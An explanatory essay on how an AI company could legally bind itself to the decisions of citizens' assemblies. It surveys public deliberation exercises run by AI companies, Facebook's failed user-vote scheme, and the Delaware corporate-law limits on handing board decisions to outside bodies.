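# How an AI company could legally bind itself to public deliberation

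## What it means for a company to bind itself to public deliberation

Public deliberation is a process in which members of the public, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, hear evidence, discuss a question and reach a decision. Governments have used it for decades on questions from electoral reform to abortion, as Siu notes in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025). More recently, AI companies have used it to ask the public how chatbots and other AI models should behave. They have treated the answers as advice and followed only some of it.

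A company could bind itself to the public's decision by writing a duty to follow it into its founding documents, giving a trust a veto, signing a contract with an outside body, or making a public promise that a regulator can enforce. Each device has limits, most of which come from the law of Delaware, the US state where Anthropic, OpenAI and most large American companies are incorporated.

### How an assembly reaches a decision

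An assembly is the group of people who deliberate, whether its organisers call it a citizens' assembly, a jury or a panel. The convener is the organisation that sets up and runs the assembly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) likens specialist conveners to vendors of election systems.

An assembly starts with a remit, which is the written question it must decide, and a population it must represent. The convener invites people at random and, from those who accept, picks a group that matches the population in age, sex, income, region and similar traits. Members read briefing material, question experts, debate the question in small groups, draft proposals and vote on them. Snohomish County, Washington, used an assembly to ask how its government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents met over three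 weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

Some exercises end without a vote on a text. In Deliberative Polling, the method of Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants answer a survey before and after they deliberate, and the results measure informed opinion. This matters legally because a company can promise to carry out a rule such as "the chatbot must not do this", but somebody must turn a finding that people grew warier of something into a rule before the company can carry it out, and whoever does that holds much of the power.

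### Advisory and binding answers

Suppose a company asks an assembly of 100 people how its chatbot should handle political persuasion. The members decide that the chatbot may set out the arguments for any position a user asks about, but must not write messages tailored to sway a particular voter. The company dislikes this answer because political campaigns would pay for such messages and a rival already sells them.

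If the assembly is advisory, the company can adopt the rule, soften it, postpone it or drop it, and owes the members at most an explanation. If the assembly's decision is binding, the company faces legal consequences for not acting on it. For example, a court might order the company to comply, or an outside body might gain the right to replace a director. The company can still breach a binding decision, just as a tenant can break a lease by leaving early, but somebody then has a legal remedy.

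The word "binding" is also used more loosely. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House that used the term "morally binding". *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement to self-regulate. Such a promise may influence the people who made it, but it gives nobody a claim in court.

### What AI companies have asked so far

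In 2023, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran one of the first exercises in public deliberation about AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how about 1,000 Americans helped draft a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

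The finished list depended on many choices by the organisers as well as on those votes. They admitted only people with some familiarity with AI. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that it judged irrelevant, hateful or technically infeasible, and the researchers then merged similar statements and reworded the rest to suit the training method. The public's list shared roughly half its concepts and values with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one small model on each list. The two models performed equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social dimensions.

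Anthropic still made the decisions about its products. Ovadya and colleagues report that it later used one clause from the public's list to train a released model. In January 2026 the company published a new and much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe Anthropic's intentions for Claude. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), a critique of the whole document, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri points out that the constitution's 79 pages do not mention the 2023 experiment.

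OpenAI began with Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme launched in 2023 that gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design and test ways for the public to set rules for AI. The teams put different questions to different groups, so there is no single count of participants. OpenAI did not commit to adopting anything the teams produced.

The company later ran an exercise of its own on the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their rankings. An AI model that applied the Model Spec to the same answers agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set others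 aside "based on principle or feasibility". The participants judged examples one at a time and did not check the final proposals, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to an assembly.

One of the changes OpenAI declined concerned political persuasion. Many participants wanted the models to produce more tailored political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the results. Here OpenAI was more cautious than the participants, the reverse of the imagined case above. It explained that its study captured individual preferences on single prompts and did not necessarily capture wider effects, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. That is a fair reason to distrust this result, and also a reason to give participants evidence and time, as an assembly would.

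Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has come closer to real assemblies. It designs and runs its Community Forums with the Stanford lab. Participants study briefing material, talk in groups of eight to ten on a video platform with an AI moderator, question experts and complete the before-and-after surveys. According to Meta, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed in 2023 what principles should guide how generative AI engages with users. In 2024, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, and how much these agents should do unprompted. Meta says the results "inform" its products and policies. An earlier forum on harassment in virtual worlds did contribute to a new moderation tool.

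For the newest forum, in November 2025, Meta joined with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft to ask 503 people in India and the United States how AI agents should be used (Meta, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*). The participants supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks. They were warier of agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to these if the user had to give final approval. A forum with more companies was due to follow in 2026, according to *People Shaping AI*, an account by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Anthropic's largest recent effort was a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI (Anthropic, 2026). This was opinion research rather than a deliberative forum, and it left no decision to the people surveyed.

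### How much power has moved

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for comparing such exercises, the Democracy Levels, which runs from L0 to L5. It measures how much decision-making power an organisation has transferred to a democratic process. Their worked example is a set of rules on AI persuasion, so the scale closely fits the imagined chatbot company.

| Level | Who decides | What happens to the persuasion rule |
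|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company alone | The company writes the rule |
| L1 | The company, after a public process that it chose to hold | The assembly recommends, and the company interprets the advice as it likes |
| L2 | The assembly by default | The assembly's text takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a process or criteria fixed beforehand |
| L3 | The assembly | The text takes effect without a veto, if it is lawful, feasible and within the remit |
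| L4 | The assembly, at times the company does not choose | A set event, such as a plan to release a new model, starts a binding process automatically |
| L5 | A system of public bodies that check one another | Those bodies also decide when and how assemblies meet |

Anthropic's 2023 experiment and Meta's forums are at L1 on this scale. OpenAI's 2025 exercise came after the paper but also fits the description of L1. Anthropic could have reached L2 with the same participants and software if it had fixed in advance how it would edit the statements and on what grounds it would accept or reject them.

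Meta has gone much further on a narrower subject. Its Oversight Board, an outside panel of appointed experts, regularly makes binding decisions on whether individual posts stay up. Ovadya and colleagues place these decisions at L4. The Board's broader opinions on policy are only advice, and Meta did not design the Board to represent the public.

A level describes how an arrangement is meant to work, not whether a court would uphold it. The framework therefore scores separately whether the organisation has committed to following the decision and whether it has the technical and legal means to bind itself. A company that announced an L3 process on its blog would have made the commitment but might have no means of binding itself to it.

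A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation with a poor process, such as one that leaves participants uninformed, may bind itself to a bad decision. A company could also use different levels for different decisions, such as L2 for releasing models and L4 for the rules on their behaviour, or make a decision binding for only two years.

### Why a sincere company might need the law

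A company could follow its assembly without binding itself, but the people who intend to do so may no longer be in charge when the assembly gives an unwelcome answer. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose duty was to a nonprofit mission, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors responsible had left. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas attribute the reversal partly to the board's lack of legitimacy. Whatever the cause, a promise that depended on those directors would have ended when they left.

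A company's owners also change. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Its new stockholders had no part in its earlier promises. Outside the AI industry, investors pressured the online marketplace Etsy into abandoning its move towards public-benefit status, a legal form with a social purpose, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*.

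A company's incentives can change even when its leadership stays the same. Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI in 2024, and Abiri notes that the company announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. In an example relevant to political persuasion, Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would stop testing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people, and would rely instead on its terms of use and on monitoring after release. OpenAI may have had good reasons for both changes, but it was free to make them alone.

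A precommitment is a step taken now that makes it harder to change course later, or attaches a penalty to doing so. It lets today's leaders restrain their successors, and themselves at times when their judgment is worse. It can also reassure rivals. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that AI companies would be more willing to slow down together if each could see the others keeping their word. The strength of a precommitment depends on how hard its easiest exit is to use. An exit is any lawful way for the company to escape its commitment, such as amending the document that contains it, merging with another company or moving to another state.

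Abiri would object to the whole approach, because he wants public institutions to hold the authority to govern AI. His objection has force even against a promise that a court would enforce, since the company still chooses the first question and the first convener. Such a promise can take the final decision away from the company on the questions it covers, but it cannot supply the democratic mandate of a legislature.

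### Where a commitment can sit in a Delaware company

Stockholders own the company's shares, elect its board of directors, and vote on the largest changes, such as most mergers. The board has the legal power to manage the company, and it appoints officers, including the chief executive, to run it day to day.

A company's internal rules are ranked. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, ranks highest and is filed with the state. Changing it normally takes a board resolution and a stockholder vote. The bylaws come next and deal with matters such as meetings and elections. Stockholders can change them, and so can the board if the charter allows it. Board resolutions rank below the bylaws, and ordinary policies, which officers can usually rewrite by themselves, rank lowest. Claude's constitution, despite its name, is a policy in this sense, and so is OpenAI's Model Spec. The "OpenAI Charter"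 is a statement of principles, separate from the company's certificate of incorporation. Both companies also have less common governance structures. A trust selects some of Anthropic's directors, and OpenAI's business has a nonprofit parent.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. In an ordinary Delaware company, they must inform themselves properly before they decide and act in good faith for the company and its stockholders. A board that promises to obey an assembly therefore has to show that it is still meeting these duties.

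To tell a strong commitment from a weak one, it helps to ask who can undo it, who can sue if the company ignores it, and what consequences the company would face for a breach. Suppose the chatbot company had promised in a blog post to follow its assembly on political persuasion. Its officers could withdraw the promise in an afternoon. If the company broke the promise, the members of the assembly would probably lack standing, the legal right to bring a claim to court, because they gave nothing in return for the promise and lost nothing when the company broke it. The consequence for the company would be some bad publicity.

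If the company moved the same promise into its charter, the officers could no longer withdraw it alone, and the board would need the stockholders' votes to remove it. The members of the assembly would still have no obvious way to sue. A stockholder might be able to, but the stockholders may be the people who profit from selling tailored messages to campaigns. Even a willing claimant would have trouble measuring the loss in money when a chatbot writes a persuasive message that the assembly had forbidden. A court order to stop would be more useful than damages, but whether a court would grant one depends on how precisely the company wrote its promise.

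## Writing the promise: subject, trigger, effect and exceptions

A court can enforce a promise only if it can tell what would count as breaking it. Suppose the chatbot company promises to "take public deliberation seriously" when it writes its rules on political persuasion. It could keep that promise by holding one poorly attended online meeting and changing nothing. Moving the promise from a blog post to a charter or contract would not make its wording clearer, so the company has to decide what it is promising before it chooses a legal device.

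The Australian state of Victoria wrote a vague duty of this kind into law. Its Local Government Act 2020 requires councils to use "deliberative engagement practices" when they prepare four documents, including their financial plans. The state body in charge of the Act set no minimum for what councils had to do, according to newDemocracy's *Learnings from Victoria* (2022), a note by an Australian foundation that designs assemblies. Councils supplied their own definitions. Maroondah City Council's *What is community engagement?* describes deliberation that "can be scaled to suit a project" and "may require independent facilitation". Under the same Act, engagement processes "must have a clearly defined objective and scope", a principle that Golden Plains Shire's *Community Engagement Policy* (2021) repeats. Despite this mandatory wording, each council still chooses the objective and scope. A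 resident who thought a council had done too little would struggle to show a breach.

### Words that create duties

British Columbia's *Electoral Reform Referendum Act* (2004) is much more exact. The Canadian province's legislature fixed the consequences before its Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform reported. If the assembly recommended a new voting system, a referendum "must be held" alongside the general election of May 2005. The result would be "binding on the government only if" at least 60% of valid ballots gave the same answer and more than half did so in at least 48 of the 79 electoral districts. In that case the government "is required to introduce the legislation" in time for the election of May 2009.

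These phrases state who must act, what they must do and by when, and anyone can check the conditions by counting. The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform explained them to voters in a few lines. The Act required the government to introduce a bill but did not require the legislature to pass it.

The assembly's proposal failed because of the thresholds, even though nearly 58% of voters supported it, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. The same vote would have passed the test in British Columbia's general Referendum Act, under which a result can bind the government if more than half of the valid ballots agree.

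*Deliberation in legal texts* (Smith, Redman and Thorburn, 2026) collects laws like these and records the clauses that design a process separately from those that make it binding. A law can have many design clauses and few binding ones. In Ostbelgien, the small German-speaking region of eastern Belgium, a 2019 decree fixes the size of assemblies, the majority they need and the members' travel allowance, but the assemblies' recommendations are not legally binding (Carnegie UK, *The Ostbelgien Model*, 2026). The decree does require a parliamentary committee to give an opinion on "whether and how" to carry out the recommendations, and to justify any refusal.

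### The clauses a drafter must settle

The first clause defines which decisions the promise covers. If the chatbot company promises to follow the assembly on "the persuasion policy", it can avoid the promise by moving an awkward rule into a different document. A safer definition covers any rule, training objective or instruction that determines whether the chatbot writes messages tailored to sway a particular voter, whichever document it appears in. The definition should also specify whether the promise covers versions of the model that other businesses build into their own products, since a political consultancy would probably use one of those.

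The trigger is what obliges the company to convene an assembly. A promise to convene one "when appropriate" has no trigger, because the company decides what is appropriate. Ostbelgien sets a schedule of at least one assembly a year and at most three. A company could instead tie the duty to an event, such as the release of a new model, but it might then avoid the duty by calling the new model an update. A promise that combines the two would require an assembly before each major release and in any case every two years, so the company could not escape the duty by relabelling its models.

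Somebody also has to frame the question. Asking "How should the chatbot help campaigns reach voters?" presupposes that it should help them. In Ostbelgien, a permanent Citizens' Council decides the wording. Its 24 members are drawn by lot from former assembly members, and a third of them leave every six months. At least two-thirds must be present to decide the wording. A company starting out has no former assembly members to draw on, so an outside convener would have to frame the first question. The company could propose wording but would not have the final say.

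The promise must also define what counts as a decision. Ostbelgien's assemblies aim for consensus and, if they cannot reach it, decide by a four-fifths majority with at least four-fifths of members present. In an assembly of 100, that would mean at least 64 votes if 80 people attended and 80 votes if everybody did. A high threshold makes it less likely that a slightly different group would have reversed the decision, but it also favours the existing rule, so the company gains from deadlock if it wrote that rule. The drafter can reduce this advantage by requiring a supermajority only for changes that loosen a restriction, or by sending a deadlocked question to a new assembly.

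If the clause sets no deadline, the company can delay for years without breaching it. Retraining a model may take months, so the clause could require a temporary measure, such as a filter, within 30 days and a permanent one by the next major release.

The decision also needs a term, which can be a fixed period or, as Ovadya and colleagues suggest, can last until a stated event, such as a model passing a particular benchmark. Either can make sense when the technology changes quickly. But if the rule lapses after two years, the company benefits from postponing the next assembly. It is better for the rule to stay in force until another assembly confirms or replaces it.

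Compliance is unusually hard to show for an AI model, because a model can break a rule its developer sincerely trained it to follow. If a company promises that its chatbot will "never" write a tailored political message, it will almost certainly break that promise. To give a court something measurable, the clause could instead require an independent tester to run a large set of requests, keep some of them secret from the company, and publish how often the chatbot complies with the assembly's rule. If the rate falls below a stated figure, the company is in breach unless it corrects the fault by a set date.

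### From a duty to consider to a direct instruction

The most important clause sets the legal effect of the decision. The table lists the options from weak to strong, with wording the chatbot company might use.

| Effect | Possible wording | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to consider | "The board shall discuss the assembly's report at its next meeting." | Broad questions about values, with no text ready to adopt |
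| Duty to respond with reasons | "Within 60 days the board shall publish its answer to each recommendation and its reasons for any refusal." | Questions whose costs the company knows better than the assembly |
| Default with an override | "The rule takes effect after 60 days unless two-thirds of all directors vote to reject it and publish their reasons." | Detailed rules on how a model behaves |
| Veto | "The company shall not offer tailored political messages without the assembly's approval." | A few serious steps that are hard to reverse |
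| Direct instruction | "The company shall adopt the assembly's text within 60 days." | Narrow questions to which any likely answer is lawful and affordable |

Directors can easily satisfy a duty to consider a report by discussing it for five minutes and moving on. A duty to give reasons is more demanding, and Ostbelgien has tested it. *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht* (Clarenne, 2023), a legal analysis of the Ostbelgien decree, explains that its drafters believed the Belgian constitution prevented them from giving assemblies any power of decision, because elected representatives must remain free to make up their own minds. The drafters instead imposed duties to debate the recommendations in public and to give a reasoned opinion. Even these duties may go further than the constitution allows. The Council of State, which advises on draft laws, later approved of a similar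 plan elsewhere in Belgium partly because the parliament there had no duty to take the recommendations into account. Company directors face a comparable problem with their fiduciary duties.

The experience so far is encouraging. Anna Stuers, the secretary of the citizens' dialogue, says in *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* that the committees explained their refusals in a "transparent, detailed and comprehensible" way, though she runs the process and so is not an independent source. Carnegie UK also credits the assemblies with policy changes. One assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, and a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. A duty to explain refusals would probably put less pressure on a company, because members of parliament have to face the same public at the next election, while a board faces only its stockholders.

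Under a default with an override, the assembly's rule takes effect unless the board votes to reject it. Directors who dislike the rule must vote against it by name and explain why. The strength of this protection depends on how many votes an override requires. If a simple majority is enough, a chief executive who can count on a majority of the board can easily override the assembly.

A veto is stronger but can only stop things. It could prevent the company from offering tailored political messages, but it could not make the company build a tool for detecting them. A direct instruction could, and so could commit the company to spending that nobody foresaw. This makes a direct instruction the hardest effect to reconcile with the board's legal responsibility for managing the company. One promise can combine several effects. The chatbot company might give the assembly a veto over tailored messages,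 treat the assembly's recommendations as the default for the chatbot's other political behaviour, and give a reasoned response to anything the assembly says about the company's lobbying.

### Exceptions for illegality and emergencies

No company can promise to break the law, and some decisions will turn out to be impossible to carry out. The usual exception, "to the extent permitted by law", doesn't specify who decides what the law permits. In practice the company's own lawyers will decide, and a cautious lawyer can find a legal risk in almost any rule. The promise could instead require a written opinion from an outside lawyer the company and the convener choose together before any dispute arises. If that lawyer finds a conflict, the company should be excused only from the unlawful part, and only in the countries where it is unlawful. The company should then have to adopt the nearest lawful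 version until the assembly can reconsider.

Emergencies need a different procedure, because an assembly takes weeks to meet. Suppose the assembly has decided that the chatbot must give the arguments for any position a user asks about. Three days before an election, the company discovers that a foreign group is using these answers to flood a country with propaganda. The company needs to be able to suspend the rule that afternoon, and its security staff are better placed than an assembly to diagnose the attack.

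A workable emergency clause would let a named officer suspend the rule on stated grounds, such as a serious risk to life or to an election, but not to avoid losing revenue. The officer would have to notify the convener and the public within a day. The suspension would end after 14 days unless an independent reviewer extended it, and the company could not start a new one on the same facts. The assembly could set limits on emergency action in advance and judge afterwards whether the company had respected them.

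Directors will probably also want a fiduciary out, a clause that lets them depart from the promise when their fiduciary duties require it. Unless the promise specifies who may invoke this exception and on what evidence, the exception can make the rest of the promise ineffective.

### Facebook's user votes, 2009 to 2012

Facebook once made a promise about user votes that included a clear trigger, a numerical threshold and the word "binding". Although the promise did not concern deliberation, it shows how a company can keep to the wording of such a commitment and still do as it likes.

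In February 2009 users protested against new Facebook terms of service that seemed to let the company keep control of their photos and posts even after they closed their accounts. Facebook withdrew the terms and offered users a say in future ones. Under the scheme Facebook (2009) announced, users could comment on changes to its governing documents and in some cases vote on them. The draft terms set the trigger for later votes at more than 7,000 comments. The result of a vote would be binding "if more than 30% of all active registered users vote". Facebook excluded decisions about the timing and rollout of its products from the scheme.

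Within weeks, five computer scientists at Cambridge called the draft "democracy theatre". Their *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme* (Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that Facebook would choose the alternatives on the ballot, decide which users counted as "active" and control how prominently it advertised a vote. Facebook could also repeat a proposal until users grew tired of voting, or avoid comments and votes altogether if it made a change for "administrative reasons", a term the draft did not define.

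Facebook held three votes.

| Vote | Proposal | Votes cast | Result | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New principles and terms, including the voting scheme | More than 600,000 | 74% in favour | About 60 million | Facebook adopted it |
| June 2012 | Revised terms and data policy | 342,632 | 87% against | About 270 million | Facebook adopted it |
| December 2012 | Further revisions, including an end to voting | 668,872 | 88% against | About 318 million | Facebook adopted it |

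After the first vote, ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009) reported that the company would treat the result as advisory but follow it anyway. The Associated Press (2009) noted that the threshold was about 100 times the turnout. Facebook said it would consider lowering the threshold but never did. Three years later, Elliot Schrage, its head of communications and public policy, wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that the process had not changed since 2009, although the number of users had grown from 200 million to more than 900 million. Because the threshold was a percentage of users, the number of voters required had more than quadrupled.

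Campaigners forced the second vote. According to EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012), the proposals drew 10,500 comments in English, and the campaign group Europe v. Facebook brought in another 30,000 in German. Only two of the eleven proposals that needed 7,000 comments to reach a vote got them. Users voted heavily against the changes, but Facebook treated the result as advisory and adopted them. The new terms also made the next vote harder to trigger. The old clause counted any comment, but the version quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Facebook (Un)Rocks The Vote* counted only "substantive" ones and did not define the word.

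On the night before Thanksgiving in 2012, Facebook emailed users a proposal to abolish voting. Schrage (2012) argued in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* that the comment trigger had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. The final vote lasted seven days and drew the largest turnout of the three votes, but less than 0.1% of users took part. The next day, Schrage (2012) announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* that the changes would take effect immediately.

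Schrage also wrote that Facebook had made substantial efforts to publicise the vote by email and in news feeds, but many users disagreed. *A Democracy called Facebook* analysed 5,269 comments from the period and found complaints that notices had landed in spam folders or arrived after voting closed. Voters could only accept or reject each package whole, so anyone who liked the new message filters but wanted to keep the vote could not express both preferences.

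Better publicity could hardly have produced 318 million votes. An assembly avoids this problem because its quorum is a share of the people who agreed to attend. But Facebook's rule had two other faults that an assembly would not fix. When a vote fell short of the threshold, the company's proposal took effect instead of the existing terms staying in place. The same process could also amend the clause that created the votes, so a vote that fell short of the threshold was enough to end all voting. A company should therefore provide that nobody can amend or remove its promise without the assembly's express approval, and find a legal device that makes this provision binding.

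### Leaving room for opposition

A well-run assembly may make opposition harder to see than it was among Facebook's voters. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that orderly deliberation can play down dissent and so hide that a consensus has left some people or subjects out. The company may keep the most contentious questions off the agenda, especially those that threaten its revenue. The sample may also miss people the technology will affect, because nobody yet knows all the uses of a general-purpose model.

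A binding decision could make this worse, because the chatbot company could answer every later critic by saying the public has already decided. Bonneau and colleagues had the same fear about Facebook's votes.

Cohen and Suzor would keep deliberation but add a capacity for outside critics to organise, a separation of powers within the system, and access to information that the company does not control. A drafter can turn much of this into clauses. To help critics organise, for example, the promise can let a petition put a question on the agenda. In Ostbelgien, 100 residents can propose a topic, although the Citizens' Council may decline it. Facebook's comment trigger was stronger because it obliged the company to hold a vote, and it was the only part of the scheme that campaigners managed to use against the company's wishes.

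The promise can separate powers by assigning different bodies to run the assembly, rule on exceptions and test compliance, and by barring the company from dismissing any of them while a decision is pending. To provide independent information, it can let opposing groups choose some of the experts and write part of the briefing material, and require the company to hand over relevant test results. Engelmann and colleagues similarly recommend that, in votes on privacy, several third parties present the choice in competing ways. Ostbelgien's decree lets members who voted against a decision attach their reasons to it, which preserves an argument that a later assembly might accept.

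The hardest clause to write is the one that allows critics to reopen a decision early. Without it, a mistake stays in force for the whole term. But if reopening is too easy, the company can fund a petition itself and keep asking until an assembly gives the answer it wants. The promise could allow one reopening per term, require new evidence, and bar petitions funded by the company or its major customers. Some opponents will ignore the procedure. Cohen and Suzor, for example, mention activists who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars in San Francisco. The promise should not require anyone, including the assembly's own members, to give up the right to protest, complain to a regulator or sue.

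## What a board may hand to an outside body

A clearly written promise is of little use if the directors had no power to make it. In Delaware, directors get their power from section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law, under which a company's business and affairs "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise (Delaware Code, *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*).

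The exception covers the charter but not bylaws, board resolutions or contracts. A charter may even transfer one of the board's powers to somebody else. That makes a charter clause the safest place for a binding promise, but stockholders normally have to vote for it, and a board acting alone can hand over much less of its power.

Suppose the chatbot company's directors want an assembly to decide the rules on political persuasion but have not amended the charter. They cannot make the assembly a board committee, because only directors may sit on one. The convener cannot become a director, because every director must be a human being. A member of the assembly could join the board, but would then owe the same fiduciary duties as the other directors and could not simply vote as the assembly wished.

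### Advice, delegation and abdication

Directors may take as much advice as they like. Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on an outsider's report, if the company chose the outsider with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the outsider's "professional or expert competence".

An assembly does not fit this description well, because its members do not serve as experts. A board could probably rely on an experienced convener's report that 71 of 100 members opposed tailored political messages after hearing the evidence, since measuring informed opinion is the convener's expertise. It could also rely on the specialists who briefed the members. But section 141(e) less clearly covers the members' conclusion that the company should give up the revenue, because that is a policy judgment. The directors would be safer if they discussed the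 conclusion, considered its cost and adopted it as their own.

A board may also delegate work if it can supervise the work and take it back. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, explains that one board acted lawfully when it hired a firm to manage its company's investments, because the board could cancel the contract at any time. By contrast, the owner of a casino gave a management company "uninterrupted control" of the business, and the owner's directors could not end the contract without a lawyer's opinion that keeping it would breach their duties. The court let a stockholder's challenge to that arrangement go ahead.

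The chatbot company could therefore lawfully let an assembly write its persuasion policy, as long as the board can cancel the arrangement whenever it wants. But the board's right to cancel also makes the assembly's policy advisory.

Directors abdicate their judgment when they agree in advance to accept someone else's decision on a matter they must decide themselves. In *Field v. Carlisle* (1949), a board agreed to exchange its company's shares for another firm's and let an appraiser set the exchange ratio within upper and lower limits. The court objected that the directors had committed the company "even before seeing the appraisal" and held that they needed the final say. The board in *Jackson v. Turnbull* (1994) lost for the same reason after it set a minimum price for a merger and let an appraiser decide whether stockholders should get more.

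A board that promises to adopt whatever text an assembly produces has likewise committed the company before reading it. A ceiling on the cost might not help, since limits did not make the appraisers' decisions valid. The comparison may not hold, because the statute specifically requires directors to settle the terms of mergers and share issues, whereas boards routinely leave product rules to officers. The legislature also softened the effect of both cases by allowing boards to tie merger and share prices to an outsider's determination. But the amendments deal with prices and give no general permission to let an outsider set business policy.

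### How much judgment directors must keep

The basic test comes from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956). Six stockholders who could choose eight directors, a majority of the board, wanted the eight to vote as a bloc. If seven of the eight agreed on a question, all eight had to vote that way; otherwise, an arbitrator would decide. The stockholders promised to try to remove any director who disobeyed.

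The Court of Chancery refused to enforce the voting arrangement, holding that stockholders cannot make agreements that largely relieve directors of "their duty to use their own best judgment" in managing the company. The Delaware Supreme Court later struck down the whole agreement on another ground but has repeatedly approved this test.

Replacing the arbitrator with an assembly would leave the same defect. The chatbot company's directors cannot sign a contract to vote for the assembly's text, or one that removes them from their seats if they vote against it. Stockholders may still elect and remove directors in the ordinary way, and a charter can give the holder of a particular share the right to elect some of them.

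A court is more likely to uphold a promise that requires the company to pay if its board overrides the outside body. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a chief executive's contract let him leave with up to $20 million if he decided in good faith that the board had "unreasonably interfered" with his management. A stockholder argued that this made it too expensive for the board to supervise him. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that every business decision narrows later choices; a company that has decided to make bricks, for example, is less free to make bottles. The board could still overrule the chief executive if it was prepared to pay.

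There is a limit to how much a contract can make a company pay for a board decision. In *Politan v. Masimo* (2023), a chief executive could claim up to $1 billion if investors replaced a third of the board. The Court of Chancery allowed a challenge to proceed because the prospect of that payment might have stopped the directors from proposing new members.

Under the reasoning in *Grimes*, the chatbot company could promise to pay $20 million to an independent fund whenever it rejects an assembly's rule. The directors would still have a choice. The payment would have to be large enough to influence them but small enough for the company to afford, and there is no formula in the cases for setting the amount. In *Grimes*, the company's financial strength counted against the stockholder's claim, so the same payment might be lawful for a large AI company but unlawful for a start-up.

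*Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998) is harder to reconcile with a precommitment. Quickturn's board used a "poison pill", a device that makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the board removes it, to resist a hostile bid. The board then added a term that barred newly elected directors, for their first six months, from removing the pill to make a deal with the bidder. The Delaware Supreme Court struck the term down. Although the term limited only one power, and only briefly, it restricted future directors on a matter of "fundamental importance to the shareholders", the sale of their company, and it was not in the charter.

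A company that binds itself to an assembly also wants to restrict future directors. Its lawyers could argue that rules on political messages matter much less to stockholders than a sale of the whole company. That argument would be weaker if the assembly could stop the company from releasing a new model, because an AI company's future may depend on that release.

Terms that are acceptable on their own can also be unacceptable in combination. In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), the NCS board agreed to put a merger to a stockholder vote and kept no right to withdraw if a better offer arrived. Two senior officers who held most of the votes committed to vote in favour. When Omnicare offered more, the directors could do nothing for the other stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court, with two justices dissenting, held the combination unenforceable and said the board should have kept an effective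 fiduciary out. Many lawyers and academics have criticised the decision, but it remains a warning against contracts that leave a board no way out. The chatbot company would run this risk if it combined a rule that takes effect automatically with an override that is nearly impossible to use and no end date.

*CA v. AFSCME* (2008) gives the most useful guidance on what a board can safely accept. The pension fund of AFSCME, a public employees' union, proposed a bylaw that would have made the software company CA repay the reasonable expenses of stockholders who ran a small number of candidates for the board and won at least one seat. The Delaware Supreme Court held that bylaws may regulate how directors make a decision but may not dictate the decision itself. This bylaw was invalid, even if stockholders voted for it, because it could force directors to pay when their fiduciary duties required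 them to refuse. The Delaware legislature authorised such repayment bylaws the following year.

Under this distinction, a bylaw could probably require the chatbot company to convene an assembly before changing its persuasion rules, wait for the assembly's report, and publish reasons for rejecting any part of it. But a bylaw requiring the board to adopt the report would dictate the decision.

A default that the board can override falls between the two. Section 141(b) lets bylaws require more than a simple majority for board action, which supports requiring two-thirds of directors to vote to reject the assembly's rule. A court might still object that the rule would take effect without the board voting for it, even if most directors opposed it.

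### Why a fiduciary out both saves and weakens a promise

A fiduciary out answers the objection in *AFSCME*, because the promise then never forces directors to choose between the contract and the law.

Directors do not get a fiduciary out automatically. Once a company has made a valid contract, they cannot break it merely because circumstances have changed. Being fiduciaries does not give them "Houdini-like powers", a phrase Laster quotes from an earlier case. A fiduciary out therefore gives the company an exit it might not otherwise have.

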